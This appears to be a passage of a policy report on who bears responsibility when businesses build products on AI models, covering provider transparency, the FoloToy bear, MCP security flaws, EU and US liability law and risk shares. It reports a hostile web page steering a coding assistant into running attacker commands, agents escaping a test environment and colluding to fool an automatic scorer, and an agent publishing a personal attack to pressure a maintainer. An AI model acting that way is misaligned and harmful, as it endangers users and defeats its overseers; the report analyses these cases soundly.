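| Microsoft | Declined to take part | | | |

A company earns a point for publishing the information, regardless of how well its safeguards work. One question is whether the company offers "built-in or recommended" measures against attacks. A company that filters every request and one that only posts a page of advice both get the point, so a developer can't tell from a top score how much work she still has to do. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of the safeguards they train into their models, and no company published enough detail for outsiders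 to repeat its evaluation.

All 13 companies keep a public log of changes to their models. But Meta, Amazon, Mistral and three others did not disclose how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for integrators to know which model they are using.

The scores are for models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the companies may have published more since. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but 55 of the 100 questions were new, so a harder test probably explains part of the drop.

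IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, had the three highest scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this information because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. A bank can demand answers before it signs a contract, but the pharmacy's developer, who signed up with a payment card, has only the information on the website.

### Limits that an integrator cannot lift

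A system prompt can change much of how a model behaves, but providers train their models to ignore some instructions, even from paying customers.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. OpenAI's hard rules come first, then the integrator's instructions, then the user's. Below these are defaults, which apply until somebody changes them. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but the model can mock a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is only a default. OpenAI calls some of its hard rules "system" level, which is confusing because an integrator can't change them in her system prompt.

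Anthropic calls integrators "operators", and its *Claude’s new constitution* describes them as one of three parties whose wishes Claude should weigh, along with Anthropic and the user. An operator can switch some behaviours on, restrict others, and let users make changes, but can't give users more freedom than the operator has. The pharmacy's developer could limit Claude to medicines and appointments, and let users who say they are pharmacists ask for more technical answers. She could not have it withhold basic safety information from a customer whose life is in danger. This last rule would also protect the child who confides in a video game character, if the model follows it.

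The model may not always follow these rules. They are hard only in the sense that no customer has permission to change them. The model learns them in training, like its other refusals, and no separate program enforces them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". An integrator who downloads a model can also remove most of its maker's rules by fine-tuning it.

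The division into hard rules and defaults also leaves a lot for the integrator to specify. Violent fiction is suitable in a tool for novelists but not in a toy, and the model can't reliably identify the product unless the developer has described it. Claude may use its judgement if a user appears to be a minor, but a short typed question often doesn't indicate the user's age.

### How providers enforce their rules

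All 13 companies in the transparency index publish who may use their models and for what, but they are less open about enforcement. Only Anthropic earned every point for its usage policy. To do so, it had to describe how it enforces the policy and publish statistics on how often it does so. Meta earned only the two points that every company got.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models. These checks don't prevent honest mistakes. The pharmacy chain is a real company, so it would pass easily regardless of what its assistant can do with customers' bookings.

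A review before launch could catch some of those mistakes. OpenAI used to require one for products built on its API, but dropped it in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible. Monitoring is cheaper and continues after launch, when models and prompts may change. But it covers only the text that reaches the provider, while a reviewer who tries the finished product can see what kind of product it is, such as a teddy bear.

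### The teddy bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, made Kumma, a $99 toy bear with a microphone and a speaker. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG published its tests of Kumma and three other AI toys. Kumma had explained where to find matches and how to light them, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

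The bear also talked about sex. When PIRG's researchers brought up "kink", it went into detail and asked about the user's own preferences, AFP reported. In conversations that lasted up to an hour, it explained sexual positions. The researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to use that word with a teddy bear. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that they were surprised the bear discussed these topics at such length and kept introducing new explicit ideas.

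PIRG announced on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". It added that its rules apply to every developer who uses the API, and that it monitors and enforces them. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit of the whole range (its statement is quoted in Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT AI teddy bear for toddlers gives dangerous answers*).

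OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy was quick and did the company significant harm. No maker of cheap cameras faced anything similar after Mirai. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the toy, even though the conversations had been passing through its own computers. FoloToy also soon found another supplier. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, called the removal of one product "a good step but far from a systemic fix".

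Either company could have prevented the harm. A more cautious model would have changed the subject, and FoloToy could have restricted the bear to stories and games. But only FoloToy was certain to know that its users were small children. Spending an hour asking the bear awkward questions before launch would probably have revealed the problem, and doing so requires no expertise in machine learning.

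### What providers cannot see

Kumma was an easy case for a provider to police because anyone could buy the bear and test it, and its maker was an identifiable company whose account the provider could suspend.

Privacy concerns make other products harder for providers to monitor. Customers tell the pharmacy's assistant about their illnesses, so the chain has good reason to want the provider to delete these conversations quickly or never store them. As of 2025, OpenAI normally kept API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and exempted some API customers that applied. An exemption protects patients if the provider has a leak, but it also prevents the provider from reviewing what the assistant told patients.

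If the pharmacy rents Claude through Amazon, its contract is with Amazon, and Anthropic may not know that a pharmacy is using the model. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack important information from their business customers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. If someone steals a developer's API key, the abuse appears under the developer's name. Suspending the account would stop the thief but also shut down the developer's product.

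None of this oversight applies to downloadable models, and five of the 13 companies in the index had released their flagship models that way. The licences can forbid harmful uses, but the provider has to rely on others to discover violations.

### Platforms for building agents

Many businesses get their agents through an intermediary rather than directly from the model provider. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents, including 13 platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own work. Nearly all of the 30 run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

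The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. They did no testing themselves, and only four companies sent substantial corrections, so an empty entry may mean that a company tests its agents but doesn't disclose it. A customer choosing between platforms can't tell such a company from one that doesn't test.

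Consumer products usually have some protections built in. Business platforms tend to offer guardrails as optional modules, and they generally leave it to the customer to add them and to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. It sensibly requires approval for an agent's actions unless the business decides otherwise. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can act in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop one that is running. HubSpot uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools, and had an outside firm try to break in, but it didn't publish the test's method or results.

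Such an agent is a joint product of HubSpot and its customers, but HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot examine the model. Neumann and Singh describe the same problem in a chain with one fewer company.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets a developer connect a model to a calendar or database without writing new code for each connection. Twenty of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index support it. In 2026 Anthropic and a security company publicly disagreed about which of them should worry about careless integrators.

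An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to a model. It can run on the same computer as the assistant or on a remote one. When both are on the same computer, the assistant's software starts the server by running a command, and the two programs then exchange text through *STDIO* (standard input/output). Anthropic's toolkits run whatever command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, an error message appears, but only after the command has run.

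Suppose the pharmacy's developer makes a settings page where staff can add a tool by typing the command that starts it. If the page has no login, a stranger can type a command that copies the customer database to his own computer, and the error message appears only after the data has been copied.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms in this way. On Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, anyone on the internet could reach the settings without logging in, and the researchers found more than 915 publicly accessible installations, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026). On Windsurf, a program for writing code with AI, a hostile web page could get the assistant to edit the MCP settings, and Windsurf then ran the attacker's command without a click from the programmer.

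The six platforms and more than ten registered flaws are better evidence than OX's larger numbers. OX counts 150 million downloads, but one developer can download the same toolkit hundreds of times, and OX's figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper limit. The company also sells protection against this kind of attack.

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX, it called the behaviour expected and said that developers are responsible for checking the commands. LangChain and Microsoft also replied that the software works as intended. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy gives the reasoning. Running a malicious server lets it do anything on the computer, and STDIO "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to isolate the server has to arrange that themselves.

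This position has considerable merit. Every major programming language has a function that runs commands, and people don't blame the language when a developer connects that function to a public web page. Flexibility is also useful, since a programmer may want to run a tool she has just written, which won't be on any list of approved programs.

OX objects that one change in Anthropic's toolkits would have protected everyone who builds on them. Instead, OX's researchers had to send more than 30 separate reports to individual projects. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, told TechTalks that the toolkits could block arbitrary commands by default. A developer who needs them would turn them on with a setting whose name makes the danger clear. That developer would lose very little, and someone who copied the code from a tutorial would at least find out what it does.

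OX also suggests a list of permitted commands, but attackers can get around such a list. OX's table of flaws includes one in a product called Upsonic, whose list allowed *npx*, a common tool that downloads and runs other programs. An attacker could use *npx* to run nearly anything. It would be safer to let the application start only complete commands that the developer has written out in advance.

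SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, but argues that so many successful attacks show that developers in general are not managing to make installation secure. OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories of MCP tools, and nine published it without a security review. The article cites GitHub, which rejected the entry, as an exception that proves secure installation is possible.

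The Model Context Protocol project had acknowledged a related gap months before OX published its report. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a 2025 proposal for the standard, notes that the rules at the time did not cover programs that install a local server with one click, possibly without showing the user the command.

### Who has done the work since

A major revision of MCP followed on 28 July 2026. It removed several old weaknesses and made a modern login standard compulsory. According to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), the security company Akamai warned that the revision also gives developers more responsibility. For example, the application now stores some information about the state of a task, and an attacker may tamper with it unless the developer checks for this. Kale (2026), who had spent two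 years building agents that use MCP, reaches a similar conclusion in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*.

The developer does get instructions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is thorough, and for a single type of attack it lists about 20 requirements for one kind of server. That detail is useful to a specialist, but the pharmacy's developer, with a manager waiting, would have to recognise which attacks apply to her system before the list could help.

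The guide forbids servers from ever accepting an access token issued for another service, but the project's own toolkit for TypeScript, a popular programming language, did accept them. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that this was one of five flaws announced on 20 October, and that to fix it developers must change a setting as well as install the update. Another flaw could send one client's answers to a different client, and to fix that one developers must change their own code. The update alone is not enough for three of the five. Integrators therefore have to finish repairing the designers' mistakes, and judging by the iPhone apps, many presumably won't.

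Experienced organisations also make mistakes with MCP. In October, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that all four had made the same mistake in their own MCP servers. The flaw, *server-side request forgery*, lets an outsider make a server fetch addresses that the outsider can't reach directly, such as those inside the owner's network. In November the security company Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens more flaws in software built around MCP. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), fixes existed for the five flaws the company had made public, but many of the others were still open.

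If Google and JPMorgan both make the same mistake, better training for small integrators is unlikely to eliminate it. OX has the stronger case on STDIO because changing one default would reach everyone, even if Anthropic is right that a developer who exposes a settings page has made an error.

### When stricter defaults are worth it

The argument works less well for filters on a model's output. Suppose a provider switches on a filter for everyone that blocks 80% of seriously wrong answers and 1% of good ones (invented numbers). At the pharmacy, with 10,000 conversations a day and ten seriously wrong answers, it would block eight of those and about 100 good answers. If the assistant passes every blocked question to a pharmacist, at three minutes each, they would take more than five hours a day.

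The chain might well accept this for questions about doses, but it would be absurd for questions about parking. A filter on talk of suicide would severely limit the service that trains helpline volunteers. The best reason to let integrators adjust such filters is that they know how the model is being used and the provider doesn't.

A filter can also make a system easier to attack. In the coding test, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter passed requests to an older model that attackers could still fool.

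Limits on access involve much less guesswork. A toolkit can reject tokens meant for another service, or commands the developer hasn't approved, without blocking a customer's harmless question about ibuprofen. Most of the problems arise when a rule is introduced, because an update that suddenly enforces it can break products that relied on the old behaviour. This may be why the TypeScript toolkit made its check a configurable setting. A compromise is to enforce the rule immediately in new projects and give existing ones a deadline. Supabase did part of this when it stopped exposing new database tables but left old ones unchanged.

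Any default that developers can switch off will sometimes fail, because a person with an error message and a deadline tends to remove whatever causes the error. Microsoft makes this harder by requiring customers to ask before they fully disable its filters, but this also makes legitimate small businesses wait for an answer. A less burdensome measure is to let developers switch off a single check for a single purpose, so that the volunteer trainers can allow frank talk about suicide and still keep the filter against prompt injection.

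## Who is legally responsible when an integrated model does harm

A customer who follows wrong advice from a pharmacy's AI assistant and falls ill could seek compensation from the pharmacy, the model provider or both. Courts have decided few claims over wrong advice from AI assistants, and the best-known one was about the price of an airline ticket.

### The Air Canada case

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the website that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and got no refund.

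Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

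The ruling is less significant than its fame suggests. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, never explaining its argument about the chatbot and relying on contract terms it didn't show the tribunal. A company with a clear disclaimer might do better.

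The ruling also settles nothing about model providers. Moffatt sued only the airline, which told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. If other courts follow Rivers, a customer can hold the integrator responsible without finding out whose model it uses. That would not settle whether the integrator can recover the money from the provider. The ruling also leaves open how much testing counts as reasonable care, so the pharmacy's developer can't tell whether 60 good answers before launch would be enough.

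Claims of this size would put little pressure on the pharmacy chain. If one in a thousand of its 3,650 serious failures a year led to such an award (an invented share), the chain would pay about 3,000 Canadian dollars a year, or perhaps a week or two of a pharmacist's wages. A claim for a serious injury would cost far more.

A later American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did involve a company behind the underlying technology. A mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide and sued both its maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue the claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The same claim would be harder to make against a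 provider that only sold API access to a pharmacy it knew nothing about.

### What EU law makes providers tell integrators

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build on them, which it calls AI systems. It calls the company behind either one a "provider", so the pharmacy is legally a provider too. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the company that trained the model keeps the duties for it, and the integrator takes on those for the system.

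The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give integrators enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum, which includes the intended tasks, usage policy, number of parameters, licence, input formats and some information about the training data. The list omits safety test results and known ways the model fails. The developer would therefore learn the number of parameters, which is of little use to her, but not necessarily how often the model gets drug interactions wrong. She could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such figures, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the requirement.

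Providers of free and open-source models don't have to give integrators this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If the pharmacy runs a small downloaded model on its own server, it may have no right to the documentation.

### When an integrator takes on heavier duties

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

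*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose system through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company takes on the Act's duties for high-risk systems because it changed the system's purpose, even though it did not change the technology. It is less clear whether those duties apply when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. Agents also fit the rule poorly, because they may begin a high-risk task that nobody assigned to them. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper and have an interest in the answer, but the ambiguity is real, and the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines in June 2026.

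| What the pharmacy does | Its likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Books appointments through the assistant | Must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI |
| Answers questions about drug combinations | The same, unless the software legally counts as a medical device |
| Ranks job applicants with the same model | Will have the duties of a high-risk provider from December 2027 |
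| Lets staff summarise CVs with a chatbot | Unclear |
| Fine-tunes the model on 100 of its own replies | Takes on no duties as a model provider |

The Act may thus require more of the pharmacy when it ranks applicants for a cashier job than when it advises a pregnant customer about ibuprofen. Medical-device law might impose comparable requirements on the advice, but the developer would need a lawyer to determine whether it does.

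An integrator with a high-risk product will have a right to better information once the high-risk rules apply, which is in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Article 25, as amended in July 2026, will then require the original provider to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give the integrator access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, Article 25 separately requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to have a written agreement on information and assistance.

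A further problem arises when systems use each other's results. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and others use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm. An update improves the ratings for elderly patients. The makers of the other systems had tested them with the old ratings, so these systems may now perform worse even though nobody has changed them. Neumann and Singh describe this kind of cascade. If the update does not count as a substantial modification of any single system, it may not trigger a new assessment of the combination.

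According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

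The pharmacy's fine-tuning would be nowhere near either figure. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. With 100 replies of 500 tokens, three passes through them and a model of 10 billion parameters, that comes to:

**6 × 10¹⁰ × 150,000 = 9 × 10¹⁵ operations**

The lower threshold is almost four million times as high. Yet in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless examples were enough to eliminate most of a model's refusals. The threshold sensibly spares small firms from documenting models they didn't train, but it is a very poor guide to whether a change has made a model less safe.

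### Dates and duties after the 2026 amendments

The amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the amendments did not postpone the duties of model providers.

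| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers, and most transparency duties for systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment |
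| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The new ban is an example of a specific duty on integrators. The ban, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, unless they have reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. A company that rents an image model and adds no checks could therefore break the law without intending any harm.

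The same regulation weakened the one duty that addresses expertise directly. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support this understanding. The stated reason was that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. Knowledge alone did little for security in the experiments with programmers, so the change may matter less than it seems. But the small companies it relieves are probably also the least likely to employ anyone who knows how models fail.

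### Liability without proof of carelessness

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, removes that requirement for many injuries and treats software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault.

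The injured person still has to show that the product was defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A patient could find it hard to prove this about a language model, but the directive lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

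The maker of a defective component, which can be software, is also liable. If a fault in the model causes the pharmacy's assistant to injure a customer, the customer may be able to claim from either the chain or the model provider. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* says that several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, so the customer can demand the full amount from any of them. If the cause is instead an outdated leaflet that the chain supplied, the provider has a good defence.

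The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, and the directive doesn't change that.

It is also uncertain whether bad advice makes software defective. The directive's recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. An Austrian newspaper once printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. A pharmacy could argue that its assistant's answers are information too. The customer could reply that the assistant generates its advice, while a newspaper only carries it, so a wrong dose is a malfunction of the software.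 The customer's argument is probably the better one, but relying on it would be risky.

Claims outside the directive depend on each country's ordinary law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind a product. EU lawmakers disagree over whether to revive the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

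### Which American state laws reach integrators

New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 regulate companies that develop the most powerful models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The pharmacy has no duties under these laws, and the frameworks will be of little use to its developer because they mainly concern catastrophic harm rather than wrong doses.

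Laws on companion chatbots apply to integrators. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers anyone who offers such a chatbot to people in California, regardless of who trained the model. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An injured user can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general enforces a similar law in that state.

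SB 243 exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant. A video game character is exempt only if it talks only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. The law would therefore probably cover a character that lets a child confide suicidal thoughts.

Another California law from 2025, AB 489, is more relevant to the pharmacy. It prohibits those who develop or deploy an AI system from suggesting that its advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. A developer could break this law by naming the assistant "Your Pharmacist" in the system prompt to make it sound friendly. She could also comply in a minute, and an inspector could check for violations as easily as for a default password.

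### Three approaches, tried on the pharmacy

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches for the EU and the UK: regulating downstream developers directly, regulating them through the model providers, and relying on liability and voluntary guidance. They exclude companies that use a model without modifying it but count tool use and prompting as possible modifications, so the pharmacy's assistant is a borderline case.

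Direct rules could require integrators to register, document their changes, test the product or report incidents. Registration would take the developer an hour. But if the law required evidence of a failure rate below 0.1%, a pharmacist would need about 50 hours to judge 3,000 answers, and would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. A platform that serves a thousand pharmacies could spread the cost of testing among them, but a chain with one developer could not. Williams and colleagues warn that such costs may drive small firms out of the market, or lead them to ignore the rules if they think nobody will check.

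They therefore propose to regulate only a few developers. A developer who modified an already regulated model would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable if she knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. This rule would exempt the pharmacy, but also a developer who destroys a model's refusals by accident. The rule might still cover her if the provider had explicitly warned her that fine-tuning could do this.

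Rules for providers would leave the pharmacy with much less to do. A provider could be required to test whether each fine-tuned model still refuses the requests it should before serving it, so the developer would not need to know that fine-tuning can remove refusals. But the provider can't check whether the leaflets are up to date or who may read the bookings. It might also respond to such rules by forbidding medical uses, or by storing patients' conversations for longer to prove that it monitors them. Many of these rules would be impractical for models that anyone can download.

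Liability lets the pharmacy decide how to prevent harm, and it covers dangers that regulators did not foresee. It imposes no expense until somebody is hurt, which is both an advantage and a weakness. Williams and colleagues point out that victims know little about how the model works and that this area of law develops slowly. Guidance could help, because courts may use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. The pharmacy's developer could also cite it when asking her manager for another week of testing.

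Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance at once, accounting for downstream changes in any rules for providers, and regulating downstream developers only if serious risks remain. They admit that verified examples of concrete harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce. This scarcity supports their caution about regulating downstream developers directly, although their proposals mostly address dangerous capabilities and lost safeguards, not everyday errors such as an open booking database.

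### Who pays under the contract

Companies can agree by contract on which of them bears the loss from a failure. But Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that they can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person under the new directive.

Suppose a customer wins £50,000 from the pharmacy, and the model was mostly at fault. If the provider's terms limit its liability to the £2,000 in fees that the pharmacy paid last year, the pharmacy bears at least £48,000 (these figures are invented). The customer could sue the provider instead, and the limit would not bind him. But the terms might also include an indemnity, which, if valid, would require the pharmacy to repay the provider for such claims.

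A bank can negotiate these terms, but the pharmacy's developer accepted them when she entered her card number. The directive lets a small maker of a software component sign a contract in which its customer waives the right to reclaim damages from it. This protects small companies that supply large manufacturers, but it doesn't help the pharmacy, a small business buying from a large supplier. The AI Act lets the AI Office publish free contract templates, but these are voluntary and meant for high-risk systems.

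Arguably, the pharmacy should pay for the harm, because it chose to offer advice about medicines, employs people who can judge the answers, and can buy insurance. A provider that had to cover every integrator's mistakes would raise its prices for careful customers too. But if the provider never pays for faults in the model, it has less reason to fix them, and the pharmacy can't fix them itself. If the pharmacy limits the assistant to booking appointments, its customers will be safer if the advice was bad, but some will ask a public chatbot the same question.

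## How much of AI risk depends on integrators

Making the pharmacy pay for harm is useful only if it could have prevented that harm. An integrator can do more than anyone else to prevent some kinds of harm, but almost nothing to prevent others.

### The case that safety depends on the application

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email may remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click a link, just as a real colleague might. The web page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the attacker doesn't have to show the model that page. So a model could avoid writing phishing emails only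 by refusing to write any emails.

Further training can't supply the missing facts. Training a model to refuse more phishing requests also makes it refuse more legitimate marketing, and making it more lenient has the opposite effect. The pharmacy's assistant would still be unable to determine whether a pharmacist or a stranger is asking for tomorrow's bookings.

Supporters of the bottleneck claim can also point to staffing. Specialists in how models fail work mostly for model providers and a few research organisations, while thousands of companies offer the public products that use these models. Other industries spread such skills more widely. Aviation authorities require airlines, as well as aircraft makers, to have staff who manage safety. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to check the mathematical models they rely on, including those they buy. A hospital chain would probably gain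 more from hiring its first safety researcher than a provider with a hundred would gain from hiring another.

This is a strong case, but Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports only part of it. They write mainly about misuse, and think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection. They also exclude people's reliance on wrong legal or medical advice and say it makes sense to study the models in those cases, so a wrong answer about ibuprofen is a poor example of their thesis.

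Narayanan and Kapoor also don't assign the remaining work to integrators. Their preferred defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which email services and browser makers run. They accept that a model should refuse some requests whatever the context, such as those for sexual images of children. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding where each one belongs takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept much of that.

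### Risks that never reach an integrator

The gravest risks people discuss mostly don't involve companies like the pharmacy. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can go straight to the most capable model they can get. *Loss of control*, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes, could begin at a provider using a model it hasn't released. Better checks on the pharmacy's booking system would not reduce either risk.

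A serious failure can occur without an integrator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

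The best reply is that integrators have some effect on these risks. Gao and colleagues found 92 iPhone apps whose servers forwarded requests from anyone. Someone a provider has banned could use such a server to reach the model under the developer's name. The model's training to refuse certain requests would still apply, but the provider would find it harder to recognise a suspicious customer. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to detect misuse by monitoring accounts than to build safety into a model, so a gap in that monitoring matters.

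Agents can also act badly in ordinary use. In a case that Anthropic (2026) describes as a warning sign, a volunteer who maintained a popular programming library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Whoever set up the agent had presumably let it publish without human approval.

How much these replies matter depends on how much of the total danger passes through integrators:

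**share of AI risk removed = share that passes through integrators × share of that part which better integration prevents**

Suppose better integration would prevent 80% of the harm that passes through integrators, and that all everyday harms pass through integrators but no catastrophes do. Someone who thinks catastrophes make up 90% of AI risk would conclude that better integration removes 8% of the total. Someone who thinks everyday harms make up 90% would conclude that it removes 72%. These two people could agree on all of this evidence about integrators, because they disagree only about how much of AI risk comes from everyday harms, which nobody has measured.

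The difference matters much more to a government or charity deciding where to spend money than to the pharmacy's developer, who cannot work on a provider's unreleased models but can restrict her own booking tool.

### Experts who misconfigured their own tests

In 2026 Anthropic and one of its partners made a basic but serious mistake in model setup. If missing expertise were the main problem, companies that train models should rarely make such mistakes.

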